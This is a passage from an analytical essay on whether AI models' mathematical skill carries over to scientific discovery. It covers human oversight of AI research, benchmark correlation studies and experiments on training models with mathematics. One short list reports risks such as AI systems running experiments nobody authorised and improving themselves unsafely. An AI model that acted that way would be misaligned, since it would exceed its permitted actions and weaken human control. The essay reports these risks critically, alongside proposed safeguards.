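A quick test can also favour a bad theory. The astronomer Johann Bode found a simple numerical pattern that fitted the known planets' distances from the Sun, except for a gap between Mars and Jupiter. William Herschel later discovered Uranus at the distance the pattern predicted, and astronomers found the asteroid Ceres in the gap. But Neptune was far from its predicted distance, and astronomers now regard the pattern as a fluke. Kepler's third law, which relates a planet's distance from the Sun to the length of its year, was correct, though it also rested on only about six data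 points.

A scientific theory may take decades to judge, as Galois's work on groups did, and the verdict depends partly on what other people do with the idea. Tao therefore doubts that anyone can grade an achievement in isolation, and he thinks it may never be possible to train this sort of judgement the way developers train models on smaller problems. There is also very little data, because science has had only one history, with perhaps a hundred well-known turning points.

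This is a good objection to Yudkowsky's claim about training AI on anything with a test, but it is much weaker against Patel's original intuition that problem-solving ability carries over from one subject to another. Kepler was not trained on the long-run fate of theories either, yet he had good enough judgement to stay with the Sun-centred theory. If people can acquire such judgement from other experience, models might too.

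Developers might also find a faster signal. Rewarding compactness, as Sanderson suggests, would have favoured Copernicus, but also Bode. Tao would like a semi-formal language for plausibility that would assess hunches and partial evidence as Lean checks proofs, but he calls this more of a wish than a plan.

The Copernicus argument supports a claim about what language models can do under present training methods, but it doesn't support the claim that they should remain tools. If someone found a way to train scientific judgement, Tao's argument would no longer apply, while Botvinick and Gershman would still want people to choose the problems.

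### Knowledge that a community holds

Another argument for keeping language models in a tool role is that scientific knowledge exists in a community of people who understand it, and not only in a stock of correct results. This is one of the values in the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which a working group of mathematicians and other scholars published in June 2026. The International Mathematical Union has endorsed the declaration, and more than 4,400 people have signed it. According to the declaration, mathematics also produces understanding and judgement among mathematicians, who need this expertise to use results and to find the next significant question.

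Tao describes five stages by which a solved problem becomes part of that shared understanding. Somebody finds a proof, somebody verifies it and somebody explains it clearly. Other mathematicians then absorb the result into their own work, and finally it enters the textbooks in a better and more general form. AI already speeds up the first two stages a great deal, and Tao expects it to improve at explanation. The last two stages depend on people reading, arguing and agreeing. Tao considers the final stage the most valuable, and points out that AI models learned their mathematics from what it produced.

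Explanations can also be too smooth. When human authors struggle with a step, they tend to show it, perhaps with an apology or an unusually careful lemma, and readers know to slow down there. A polished AI proof may present hard and routine steps in the same tone. Tao reproduces a page from a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain that Tao covered in frustrated notes when he was young. He learned how Bourgain thought by struggling through such papers.

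Some writers go further and deny that the new results are mathematics. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede argue that people must be able to share a proof and gain insight from it, which the AI proofs have so far not allowed. In The Week's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, the mathematician Eugenia Cheng compares the proof to a helicopter flying to the top of Everest, which is a great achievement in helicopter technology but has nothing to do with mountaineering.

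Mathematicians can now rely on the many theorems they had proved by assuming the Riemann hypothesis, whether or not anyone has followed the 17 million lines of Lean, so the comparison is apt only if the climb was the whole point. Tao's account fits this better because it treats the code as a proof, with most of the work of understanding it still to come. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes his recommendation that mathematicians attach less prestige to being first and more to digesting proofs.

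### A tool role in practice

A system leaves the tool role when it decides what is worth investigating or has the final word on what counts as an answer. The number of steps it takes on its own is a less accurate test. King distinguishes four kinds of system. An assistant searches the literature, analyses data or writes code under close direction. An agentic system carries out a whole computational project. A self-driving laboratory chooses and runs physical experiments within a fixed area. An AI Scientist forms hypotheses, tests them and revises its theories. King's own robot Adam did all of this in the 2000s, with experiments on yeast genes, but people had picked yeast genetics and built the robot for it. So a system can be highly autonomous and still do a bounded task.

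Under the Leiden Declaration, only human authors are responsible for a paper's correctness and citations, and they should not give credit or responsibility to an automated system. They should also disclose the tools they used. Jimenez and colleagues report growing agreement among publishers that an AI system can't be an author. For laboratory work, they suggest that a person explicitly authorise any physical experiment or irreversible step that an AI system initiates, and that the laboratory log these decisions.

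Checking the AI's output takes the most work. *From Solvers to Research* summarises how Martin Hairer, another Fields medallist, uses AI. He tries to find flaws in its arguments, traces its claims to their sources, rewrites the material in his own words and discloses the AI's contribution if it affected the mathematics.

Klowden and Tao describe a case that shows why tracing sources matters. Tao helped to organise an effort to record, on a website of open problems, what AI search tools had found in the literature about each problem. The tools then began relying on those reports as authoritative, which made it harder to find anything new.

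Someone still has to check that a formal statement matches the intended theorem, because Lean can't. Fermat's Last Theorem is about positive whole numbers, but a careless translation might also allow zero. The equation xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ would then have easy solutions, such as x = 0 and y = z = 1, and Lean would certify a "disproof" of the theorem.

A signature can easily become a formality. Jimenez and colleagues worry that scientists may hand over their judgement without noticing, and point to evidence that fluent AI answers weaken critical thinking. Nobody can check 17 million lines of code by reading them, so whoever signs a proof of that length is relying on Lean. The Leiden Declaration suggests that professional bodies could also require a human description of the central argument, which would at least show whether the signatory understands it.

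### AI scientists and the cost of delay

Jimenez and colleagues argue that AI systems are becoming participants in research rather than just tools, and that scientific institutions should govern them as such. Some of these researchers built Denario, a system in which several AI agents work like a research group. Such systems can usefully divide the work so that one agent proposes models, another criticises them, a third tests them against data and a fourth coordinates the rest. In a demonstration, Denario was asked to find the hidden symmetries that keep certain alternative theories of gravity free of "ghosts", a type of unphysical behaviour, and it did so on its own. Human intuition leaves most possible theories unexplored, and the hope is that systems like this can search far more of them.

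The same essay lists serious dangers:

- help with weapons or other harmful uses
- experiments that nobody authorised
- a flood of plausible but false papers
- research groups that all use the same methods because they consult the same models
- the loss of human expertise
- AI systems that improve themselves unsafely

Its remedies include a machine-readable record of what AI contributed to each paper, code that others can rerun, and funding for unfashionable methods and independent replication.

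Despite the talk of AI scientists, Jimenez and colleagues' proposal still leaves people to decide which questions matter and to take responsibility for the answers. In practice this is close to Botvinick and Gershman's position, but the reasons differ. Jimenez and colleagues rely on the idea that AI explores possibilities already latent in existing knowledge, while people create new ones. This is a claim about what AI can do, and a model that introduced a fruitful new concept would undermine it.

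The more direct objection to a tool role is that it will prevent or delay discoveries. King argues that science has to become much more productive to deal with problems such as climate change, cancer and antibiotic resistance, and that AI is the only feasible way to achieve this. Klowden and Tao want AI to stay centred on human needs, but they think strict regulation now would mostly stop good uses, such as faster research, and leave the malicious ones in place. The Leiden Declaration openly accepts the possible delay and asks mathematicians to consider whether its values "may be worth a delay in obtaining results" when the available tools conflict with them.

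The harm from slower research depends on the field. If a theorem in number theory arrives a year late, few people outside the subject will suffer, and understanding is a large part of what number theorists produce. People die when a new antibiotic is delayed by a year, and the patients don't need anyone to understand exactly why it works. Botvinick and Gershman allow for this, since their demand for human understanding applies to basic science. Their other demand holds up well in medicine, because which disease to work on first is a question of values, and people can answer it in far less time than the research takes.

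Most of the delay would come from checking. Schaffner and Torgler's *AI shifts scientific excellence from output to judgement* describes output as abundant and accountable judgement as scarce, and Tao expects proofs to accumulate faster than people can verify, explain and review them. The more the models produce, the more work waits for human approval. Institutions under that pressure are more likely to check less carefully than to stop choosing the questions themselves.

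## How test scores go together in people and in models

Patel was generalizing from people when he guessed that any model able to win IMO gold would surely be AGI. A teenager who can solve olympiad problems is usually good at many other mental tasks too, a pattern psychologists have measured for more than a century.

In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people's scores on very different mental tests are positively correlated. Someone who scores above average on vocabulary will probably also score above average on arithmetic or on completing visual patterns. (A correlation of 1 means that two scores rise and fall exactly together, and 0 means that one does not help predict the other.) Spearman proposed that a single quantity, now called the general factor or g, contributes to performance on all the tests. According to Krakauer's summary of later research, one factor typically accounts for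 40–60% of the variation in people's scores on a set of tests. General factors from different sets of tests correlate with each other at more than 0.95, and g also predicts school results, job performance and health.

Psychologists still disagree about why test scores correlate. Spearman thought of g as a kind of mental energy. Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that every test draws on many small mental processes, and that two tests correlate because they happen to share some of them. A more recent theory is that abilities help each other to grow, as when a child who reads well learns more science. All three theories predict positive correlations between all tests, so we can't use the correlations to determine which is right. The same problem arises with language models.

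### What early mathematical results predict

The best evidence on olympiad contestants comes from *Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaulé, 2018), which matched all 4,710 people who competed at the IMO between 1981 and 2000 to records of doctorates and of mathematical publications up to 2015. About 22% had earned a doctorate in mathematics, and 0.2% had won a Fields Medal, the most famous prize in the subject.

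Contestants can score up to 42 points. Among contestants from the same country and year, each extra point was associated with a one-percentage-point higher chance of earning a mathematics doctorate, 2.6% more publications and 4.5% more citations. A ten-point gap therefore corresponds to a difference of about ten percentage points in the chance of a doctorate, which is large compared with the average of 22%. The link with publications and citations was almost as strong among the 1,023 contestants who earned doctorates, so high scorers' greater chance of becoming mathematicians doesn't fully explain it.

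High scorers at the International Mathematical Olympiad may do better later because a medal helps their careers. Agarwal and Gaulé tested this by comparing contestants just above and just below the medal thresholds. In 2000, 30 points earned gold and 29 earned silver. Contestants with those scores are almost equally good, but only one can list a gold medal on a university application. If the medal itself helped, those just above the threshold should have had clearly better careers. The estimated differences were close to zero, though not very precise. The score therefore seems to reflect something about the contestants themselves, which could be talent, practice or both.

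Points on the two hardest problems of each contest predicted later success better than points on the other four. This fits Patel's intuition particularly well, because the hardest problems are the most likely to need a new idea.

Still, IMO scores alone explained only about 8% of the variation in doctorates, publications and citations. The figure would probably be higher in an ordinary group of teenagers, because a predictor looks weaker when everybody in the sample already scores high on it. Height, for example, is a weak predictor of who will do best among professional basketball players, though it is a good predictor of who becomes one. Differences in opportunity explain some of the remaining variation. Contestants from low-income countries were 16 percentage points less likely to get a mathematics doctorate than equally good contestants from rich countries, about the same effect as scoring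 15 points lower.

Mathematical research is fairly similar to contest mathematics, though Agarwal and Gaulé list some differences. Olympiad problems are known to have solutions, and contestants have only a few hours and no books or colleagues, while research also involves forming concepts and hypotheses. But using contest results to predict performance in mathematical research can't show that the ability extends to biology.

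In *Finding Young Einsteins*, Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang (2024) checked which of the 2010 to 2023 winners of 126 major prizes in mathematics, the natural sciences, computer science and engineering had competed at one of five international olympiads as teenagers. One in 56 IMO gold medallists has won such a prize, compared with one in 862 graduates of Caltech, which had the best record of the universities they examined.

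IMO contestants won about 88 of the 2,124 prizes, all but eleven of them for mathematics. They won nearly 13% of the mathematics prizes and less than 1% of the rest. This is weak evidence that their ability is narrow, because people who love contest mathematics tend to become mathematicians, and nobody knows how they would have done in other subjects. They also won more prizes outside mathematics than former physics olympiad contestants won in all subjects, although the mathematical olympiad is older.

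The share of great mathematicians who competed in contests is a popular but misleading statistic. The International Mathematical Olympiad's *Former IMO Contestants Among the 2026 Fields Medalists* (2026) reports that former IMO medallists received 14 of the 26 Fields Medals awarded between 1994 and 2018, and two of the four in 2026. These figures measure how often Fields medallists were good at contests. The value of contests as a proxy depends instead on how often people who are good at them go on to do great work, which is a much smaller share.

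The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth starts earlier in life and covers more kinds of achievement. It is tracking 5,000 people over 50 years (Vanderbilt University, *Future career path of gifted youth can be predicted by age 13*, 2007). All of them scored very high by age 13 on the SAT, an American university entrance test meant for much older students. In *Contrasting Intellectual Patterns Predict Creativity in the Arts and Sciences* (2007), Park, Lubinski and Benbow followed 2,409 of them, all in the top 1% of ability, for more than 25 years. They examined each person's combined score and tilt, which is the mathematics score minus the verbal score. Tilt at 13 correlated with the kind of creative work they did by middle age, in literature or in science and technology.

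A year later the same team published *Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity*, a test of whether high scorers produce more patents and papers only because they stay at university longer. The team grouped 1,586 participants by their highest degree. At each level (bachelor's, master's and doctorate), the share with at least one patent or scientific publication rose with the mathematics score from childhood.

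In people, early mathematics scores predict original technical work decades later, although the evidence comes from highly selected groups and most of the outcomes are technical. The finding about tilt also suggests that a mathematics score partly reflects mathematical ability in particular, as well as general ability.

### Correlations between benchmarks

Test scores correlate in models as they do in people, only more strongly. Epoch AI calculated rank correlations between 15 benchmarks, using every pair that had at least five models in common. A rank correlation measures how similarly two tests rank the models. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories, such as mathematics and programming. A model's mathematics score therefore predicted its rank on other kinds of test almost as well as it predicted its rank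 on another mathematics test.

Epoch AI warns that nearly any two benchmarks will correlate if the comparison includes models released years apart, because newer models are better at almost everything. Similarly, shoe size correlates strongly with vocabulary across all the pupils of a school, because both increase with age, but the correlation mostly disappears among pupils of the same age. Epoch AI thinks the spread in release dates helps explain some of the high correlations it found, including some that involve FrontierMath.

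### Principal components

Comparing every pair of benchmarks is awkward when there are many. Principal component analysis instead summarises the whole table of scores. The first component is the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variation between models. The second is the weighted sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures the most remaining variation, and so on.

Here is an invented example with four models and three tests.

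| Model | Mathematics | Programming | Office tasks | Average | Mathematics minus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 20 | 15 | 20 | +5 |
| B | 35 | 40 | 45 | 40 | −5 |
| C | 55 | 60 | 65 | 60 | −5 |
| D | 85 | 80 | 75 | 80 | +5 |

The first component gives all three tests equal weight, so it amounts to the average. The mean for each test is 50, and the squared distances of the scores from that mean add up to 6,200. If every model had scored exactly its own average on all three tests, the total would have been 6,000, so the first component captures 97% of the variation. The second component is the difference between mathematics and office tasks, and it accounts for the remaining 3%. Two numbers per model are enough to rebuild the table, its average and how far its mathematics score is above or below that average. For Model B these are 40 and −5, so it scores 35 in mathematics, 40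 in programming and 45 on office tasks.

The 97% component, and the 0.90 correlation between mathematics and office tasks, may reflect improvement over time rather than a general ability. If developers released the four models one year apart, scores on every test have a trend of 20 points a year. Subtracting that trend leaves mathematics scores of +5, −5, −5 and +5 and office scores of −5, +5, +5 and −5, which have a correlation of −1. Each model that was unusually good at mathematics for its year was unusually bad at office work, so the 0.90 would badly mislead a buyer choosing between this year's models.

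Real scores are less extreme. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that the first component accounted for about half the variation. Its twelve largest weights, which make up 80% of the total, were all positive and fairly similar. They ranged from 0.19 for Tier 4 of FrontierMath to 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Practice problems in the style of the AIME had a weight of 0.28. Tier 4's weight may be low just because most models of the time solved almost none of it, and a test that nearly every model fails can't correlate much with other tests.

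The second component was barely larger than random numbers would produce, but it had a recognisable meaning. Models scored high on it if they were good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer or running a simulated factory, and poor at questions about video and at FrontierMath's Tier 4. A colleague of the analyst recognised this pattern as Claude's, and the essay calls the component "Claudiness". The five highest-scoring models were all Anthropic's, and the five lowest, including GPT-5, were all OpenAI's.

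### One ability or many

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the large first component, which it calls "deep" and "contingent".

In the deep case, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does at tasks that look unrelated. A developer can only raise that ability, which improves performance on all of them at once. The early history of language models looked like this, with training on ordinary web text producing systems that beat specialised programs at many language tasks.

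In the contingent case, models have many separate abilities, and improving one does not improve the others. Developers work on all of them at once because customers want models that can do everything. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, fits this case because its skill at Go was no use for anything else.

The invented table fits both explanations. Perhaps model D's developer found a better general training method, which raised all three scores. Or perhaps the developer was rich enough to hire three teams to build good practice material, one each for mathematics, programming and office work. The scores would be the same either way, and so would every correlation and component. Adding models or benchmarks wouldn't help tell the explanations apart as long as developers kept improving everything together.

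If the developer switched to training only on mathematics, the model's score on office work would keep rising in the deep case but stop rising in the contingent case. Experiments that train a model on one subject and test it on another are therefore better evidence than any table of scores. Epoch AI also suggests trying an unusual benchmark that nobody has trained for.

Epoch AI sees Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent case. Anthropic had concentrated on agentic programming, and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training material may be better evidence, because such material would be a poor investment if any training improved everything. This isn't conclusive either, since specialised training could also improve performance on many other tasks.

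Later results show how hard it is to settle the question from scores. By June 2026, Claude Fable 5 was well ahead of GPT-5.5 on Tier 4, so the earlier weakness was gone. Anthropic may have started training much harder on mathematics, or the models' general ability may have risen until Tier 4 became easy, and the new score is consistent with either explanation.

Some abilities may well be closely linked and others nearly independent. Epoch AI points out that progress could be broad even if scores rise together only because developers work on each ability, as long as developers can afford to pay for every improvement separately. Broad progress would then depend much more on continued investment.

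### Removing release dates and model size

Researchers can at least check how much of the general factor remains after removing the obvious common causes. Krakauer analysed 19 models with scores on five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, programming and science. The first component accounted for 90% of the variation, far more than in people. After he subtracted each benchmark's trend over time, it still accounted for 77%, and every pair of benchmarks remained positively correlated.

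Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used newer models and more benchmarks. The main analysis covers twelve benchmarks and 96 model configurations, with some models appearing several times under different reasoning settings. The largest factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks share, and 59.6% after an adjustment for release date. The sample is too small to establish the true size of the drop, or even whether there is one. Two other analyses found similar unadjusted figures. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a single factor with 75% of the variation across 156 models, and *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports one with almost 70%, plus perhaps two smaller ones.

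So the general factor in the real data remains after correcting for dates, unlike the one in the invented table. Even a large drop wouldn't have refuted the deep explanation. If a single underlying ability improves every year, subtracting the trend also subtracts much of that ability. Zhu similarly argues that the part of the scores that follows the calendar includes real progress.

Model size is the other obvious common cause, since bigger models do better at most things. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) uses far more data, covering 4,395 openly available models and 19 kinds of question, from logical deduction to spotting sarcasm. The average rank correlation between scores on two kinds of question was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after Kearns removed the part of each score that model size predicts. Size therefore accounts for some of the correlation,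 but a good deal remains.

The percentages are somewhat unreliable because they depend heavily on the method. In Kearns's simplest analysis, one factor held 72% of the shared variation. When he rescaled the scores to allow for guessing and for the ceiling at 100%, and also took account of model size, that factor split into three, with 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns interprets the original factor as mostly a stand-in for size. But rescaling alone, without any information about size, gave almost the same split, so the rescaling seems to account for most of the change. When Zhu tried a similar rescaling on the newer models, the largest factor's share instead rose to about 92%. Benchmark scores do have a strong common component, but whether it holds 50% or 90% of the variation depends as much on the analyst's choices as on the models.

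### Does a mathematics benchmark measure mathematics?

Kearns takes from psychology a two-part approach to construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it is meant to. Tests of the same ability should correlate with each other (convergent validity), and they should correlate less with tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). If FrontierMath scores correlated as strongly with history quiz scores as with scores on other mathematics tests, we would have no good reason to say that FrontierMath measures mathematical ability rather than a general skill at benchmarks.

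Epoch AI's median correlations, 0.79 between benchmarks in the same domain and 0.68 between benchmarks in different domains, show good convergent validity and rather poor discriminant validity. Test designers would see the poor discriminant validity as a flaw, but it favors the proxy view, because a mathematics score can only stand for a broad ability if it correlates with much more than mathematics.

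Zhu examined the same issue for four benchmarks meant to represent paid work, such as GDPval, which consists of professional tasks. The four didn't form a factor of their own. Zhu then tried to predict each of them from the other eleven benchmarks. A model's average on those eleven accounted for 77% of the variation in the paid-work scores. Using three factors instead raised this to 81% with the statistical methods that fitted best, but the improvement reversed with others. In mid-2026, then, one could predict a model's score on a test of professional tasks quite well from its scores on the rest of the leaderboard. But the eleven benchmarks always included the other three about paid work, which makes the prediction easier than one from academic tests alone.

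The pair of tests in Krakauer's data most relevant to scientific insight is MATH, a set of competition problems, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Scores on the two correlated at 0.86 even after he removed the trend over time. He then subtracted the general component to see which tests still went together. The remaining correlation between mathematics and science was 0.92 among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 0.13 among models from the following six months. Krakauer suggests that developers had begun to specialise, but each period contains only a handful of models, so the fall could easily be due to chance. GPQA's questions also have known answers, so a model can do well on them without being able to discover anything new.

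Krakauer reads too much into another result. After he subtracted the general component, most of the remaining correlations were negative, averaging −0.24, and he takes this as a sign of hidden specialised abilities. But the subtraction itself makes some negative correlations unavoidable. If we subtract a student's average mark from each of five marks, the five leftovers must add up to zero, so they can't all be high together. With five tests that contribute about equally, the average correlation between leftovers has to be close to −0.25 whatever the students are like.

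### Creativity scores

None of these benchmarks was built to measure originality. For *AGC-Bench*, Beaty, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) ran 83 models on 67 published creativity tests covering brainstorming, problem solving, science and technology, storytelling, figurative language and humour. One factor explained 81.5% of the variation across these six areas, so a model that scores well on humour also tends to score well on science and technology.

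Creativity scores correlated at 0.55 with a test of reasoning in which models solve letter puzzles in shuffled alphabets, and at 0.62 with a test of general knowledge. These correlations are substantial, but loose enough that a model can do well on one test and worse on another. Telling models to be creative raised their creativity scores on a smaller set of tasks by 1.4 standard deviations (a measure of the typical spread), while turning on extended reasoning raised them by only about 0.3. This is some evidence that the creativity tests measure more than reasoning, and that the kind of reasoning that helps so much in mathematics helps less with these tasks.

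Beaty and colleagues also gave five of the tasks to people, and the best person beat the best model. Creativity was more general in models than in people. A person who tells good stories may be only average at coming up with scientific hypotheses.

If this finding holds up, it is encouraging for the proxy view, which predicts a broad factor. But the models date from 2024 to 2026, so some of the common factor is probably just progress over time. And the tests mostly reward ideas that are unusual and fit the task, such as a new use for a household object. Beaty and colleagues acknowledge that the tests can't assess creativity that changes how people think about a whole subject, as Galois's work on groups did.

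### From people to models

Abilities that correlate in people can be unrelated in machines. People who are quick at mental arithmetic tend to do well on other mental tests. A pocket calculator is quicker than any of them, but its speed doesn't suggest that it would be good at anything else. Arithmetic speed helps predict people's other abilities because they all learn arithmetic with the same sort of brain and a roughly similar amount of practice, so differences in speed partly reflect differences that also affect other mental tasks.

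Olympiad scores work the same way. Contestants train hard, but only for a few years and alongside school. If we learned that a contestant had done nothing but olympiad problems since the age of four, we would still admire the medal, but we would expect less of the contestant in other subjects. A developer can give a model more practice problems than a person could attempt in a lifetime and check every answer automatically. The model's score may then reflect how much the developer cared about mathematics more than what the model can do in biology.

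Language models aren't a natural population either. Kearns lists several reasons statistical methods developed for people may not carry over to them. Companies may release only the models that did well in internal tests, the population changes very quickly, and a model's size, which its developer chooses, affects nearly every score. Many models are also closely related, such as different sizes of the same design, so a hundred models provide much less independent information than a hundred people.

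The correlation between mathematics scores and other test scores is based only on models built to be good at many things. AlphaGo and Google DeepMind's specialist olympiad systems of 2024 couldn't have attempted a history quiz or an office task. Including such systems would weaken the correlation, but they have no scores on the other tests, so they are left out of the analysis.

Krakauer reports that Ilić and Gignac, who analysed 591 models in 2024, prefer to call the common factor achievement rather than intelligence, because they thought it resembled acquired knowledge more than skill with unfamiliar problems. Similarly, a student who has studied every subject at school will get good marks in all of them, but those marks are a poor guide to how the student would do in a subject the school doesn't teach.

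Mathematical skill in models may still be broad, because models differ from people in ways that could make it transfer to other fields more easily. A gifted young mathematician who wants to work on proteins has to spend years learning biology first, while a language model has already been trained on most of the textbooks. The human evidence is a good reason to take the proxy view seriously, but the strength of the link in models has to be measured directly.

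## Experiments that train models on mathematics and code

Researchers can test whether learning mathematics helps a model in other subjects by training a copy of the model on mathematics alone, then testing both versions on those subjects. If the copy is clearly better at biology questions, the mathematics training must be the cause, because nothing else differs between the two. Researchers can't isolate this effect from the benchmark scores of commercial models, because developers work on every subject at once.

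A model trained on mathematics or code can score higher in another subject because it reasons better, or just because it has learned to put its answer where the grading software reads it. The second explanation probably accounts for some of the largest published effects.

### An audit of open models

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, first examined over 20 freely available models with strong mathematics scores. They compared each model with the one its developers had started from, using twelve benchmarks in three groups:

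- mathematics: AIME 2024, AIME 2025, MATH500 (school competition problems) and OlympiadBench
- other reasoning: GPQA Diamond (graduate science), LiveCodeBench (programming contests), ACPBench (planning) and HeadQA (exams for healthcare specialists)
- non-reasoning: CoQA (a conversation about a passage), IFEval (following exact instructions), HaluEval (spotting invented claims) and MC-TACO (common sense about time)

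To express transfer as one number, they defined a Transferability Index. The relative gain on a benchmark is the change in score divided by the starting score, so a rise from 40 to 50 is a relative gain of 0.25. The index is then

Transferability Index = (average relative gain on the other group ÷ average relative gain on mathematics) × 100%

An index of 100% means that the other scores grew by the same proportion as the mathematics scores. A negative index means that the other scores fell while the mathematics scores rose.

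All nine of the listed models trained by supervised fine-tuning had a negative index on the non-reasoning tasks, while five of the six trained by reinforcement learning had a positive one. On the other reasoning tasks, the index was positive for eight of the nine supervised fine-tuning models and all six reinforcement learning models. Huan and colleagues' summary that most models fail to transfer their mathematical gains therefore fits the non-reasoning tasks much better than the reasoning ones.

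The audit is weak evidence about the effect of the training method, because the models also differ in size, training material and starting point. The three highest reasoning scores in the reinforcement learning group are particularly hard to interpret. One of those models was trained on a collection that included chemistry and business questions. The other two started from models that scored 0% on both AIME contests. The formula would divide by zero in those cases, so the reported indices of 93.7% and 88.5% must depend on some adjustment. Two models of equal size make a better comparison. LIMO-32B, trained by imitation, has indices of 16.8% and −6.7%, while DAPO-Qwen-32B, trained by reinforcement learning, has 15.8% and −6.8%.

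### One model trained in two ways

To isolate the effect of the training method, Huan and colleagues trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, a model with 14 billion parameters, on about 47,000 mathematics problems. One copy learned by reinforcement, making 16 attempts at each problem and receiving a reward for correct final answers. Another copy learned to imitate a larger model's solutions to the same problems, excluding solutions with wrong answers.

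| Benchmark | Original | Imitation | Reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 9.3 | 37.0 | 38.0 |
| MATH500 | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| OlympiadBench | 27.9 | 25.0 | 33.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| HeadQA | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| CoQA | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| MC-TACO | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
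| IFEval | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

The two copies scored about the same on three of the four mathematics tests. Outside mathematics, the reinforcement copy improved on all eight tests while the imitation copy got worse on six, a difference that could not be seen in their AIME scores.

In one test, each copy had to repeat the request word for word and then write an email to a boss announcing a resignation. The reinforcement copy did both. The imitation copy went over what the instructions meant again and again, for more than 3,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and never wrote the email. It had learned from the larger model to reason at length, and it did so even when there was nothing to work out.

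Huan and colleagues also measured how far each copy had moved from the original model by checking how highly the original would have ranked each token the copy wrote. On the email, the ranking had changed for 14 of the reinforcement copy's tokens and 158 of the imitation copy's. This makes sense because reinforcement learning strengthens the model's own successful attempts, whereas imitation pushes every sentence towards someone else's way of writing. Part of the advantage of reinforcement learning is therefore that it does less damage, which is different from transferring mathematical skill to a new subject.

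### Working out the index

The reinforcement copy's index on other reasoning tasks can be calculated from the table. Its AIME 2024 score rose by 42.7 points from 13.0, a relative gain of 3.28. The relative gains on the other three mathematics tests are 3.09, 0.45 and 0.21, and the average of all four is 1.76. On the other reasoning tests, the relative gains are 0.35 for GPQA Diamond, 0.37 for LiveCodeBench, 5.11 for ACPBench and 0.07 for HeadQA, which average 1.48. Dividing 1.48 by 1.76 gives an index of about 84%.

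Huan and colleagues report 79.6%. They also report an average score of 60.0 for the copy on these four tests, though the mean of the four scores is 51.0. Neither discrepancy matters much. The much bigger problem is that ACPBench accounts for almost seven-eighths of the total gain, because the original model scored only 10.7 on it. Without ACPBench, the average gain falls to 0.26 and the index to about 15%.

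Including ACPBench in the index also obscures the difference between the training methods. The imitation copy got worse at programming and at healthcare questions, yet its index is about 86% with ACPBench, slightly better than the reinforcement copy's, and about −0.5% without it. A third copy, which imitated short solutions with no lengthy reasoning, has a reported index of 741.5%, mainly because the formula divides by the improvement in mathematics, which was very small.

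So reinforcement learning on mathematics did help with other reasoning tasks, and imitation mostly didn't, but the claim that about 80% of the gain carried over doesn't hold up. The figure for non-reasoning tasks doesn't hold up either, because the published index of 29.3% drops to about 5% without CoQA, another test with a very low starting score.

The 15% figure is also unreliable, because low starting scores on the two AIME contests inflate the mathematics gain in the same way. The copy trained with reinforcement learning gained an average of 26 percentage points in mathematics and 9.5 on the three remaining reasoning tests, more than a third as much. Some of the improvement did transfer, but how much depends heavily on how one measures it.

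### A second run of the experiment

An ACPBench score of 10.7 is suspicious because the test is multiple-choice, and random guessing would usually do better. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained the same Qwen model on essentially the same problems, and in their tests the untrained original scored 54.3. Reinforcement learning raised this to 66.1. Most of the 55-point jump in the first experiment was therefore probably a matter of how the original model gave its answers, and had little to do with planning. Applied to the new scores, the index formula gives about 20% for other reasoning tasks. (Cheng and colleagues used a different fourth mathematics test, so the comparison is approximate.)

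They also tested more widely, on 14 benchmarks outside mathematics. The model trained with reinforcement learning improved on eight and got worse on six. Its programming score on LiveCodeBench rose from 29.4 to 35.3, and its science score on GPQA Diamond rose from 42.4 to 47.3. Its score for using software tools fell from 30.9 to 22.7. It also got worse at following instructions and at spotting invented claims. Huan and colleagues had found small improvements on both of those tests, so small changes on a single benchmark are not very stable.

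In one tool-use failure, the prompt asked for five facts about the physical characteristics of axolotls, with sources. The original model made one correct request to a fact-finding tool and stopped. The trained model made the same request, but then made up further exchanges and repeated the request several times, so the marking software rejected its answer. Reasoning at length had helped in mathematics, but this task required the model to stop after one request.

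After the same mathematics training, Google's Gemma-3-12B did worse, improving on four of the 14 tests and declining on ten. But its MATH500 score rose only from 80.9 to 82.9, so it had gained little mathematical skill that could transfer. Its results are therefore weak evidence against transfer in general.

The imitation results are more worrying for anyone who uses mathematics scores as a proxy. The Qwen copy that learned by imitation scored 63.0 on AIME 2024, nearly twice the reinforcement copy's 33.1, yet it got worse on ten of the 14 other tests. It scored zero on two of them, which suggests that it often failed to give an answer in the required form. The Gemma copy trained by imitation got worse on all 14.

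Cheng and colleagues found some transfer in the other direction, from programming to mathematics. When they added 5,000 coding problems to the 48,000 mathematics problems, the Qwen model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 33.1 to 46.2, and its other three mathematics scores rose too. This result comes from only one training run, but it is what one would expect if the two subjects share some skills.

### New methods or better choices

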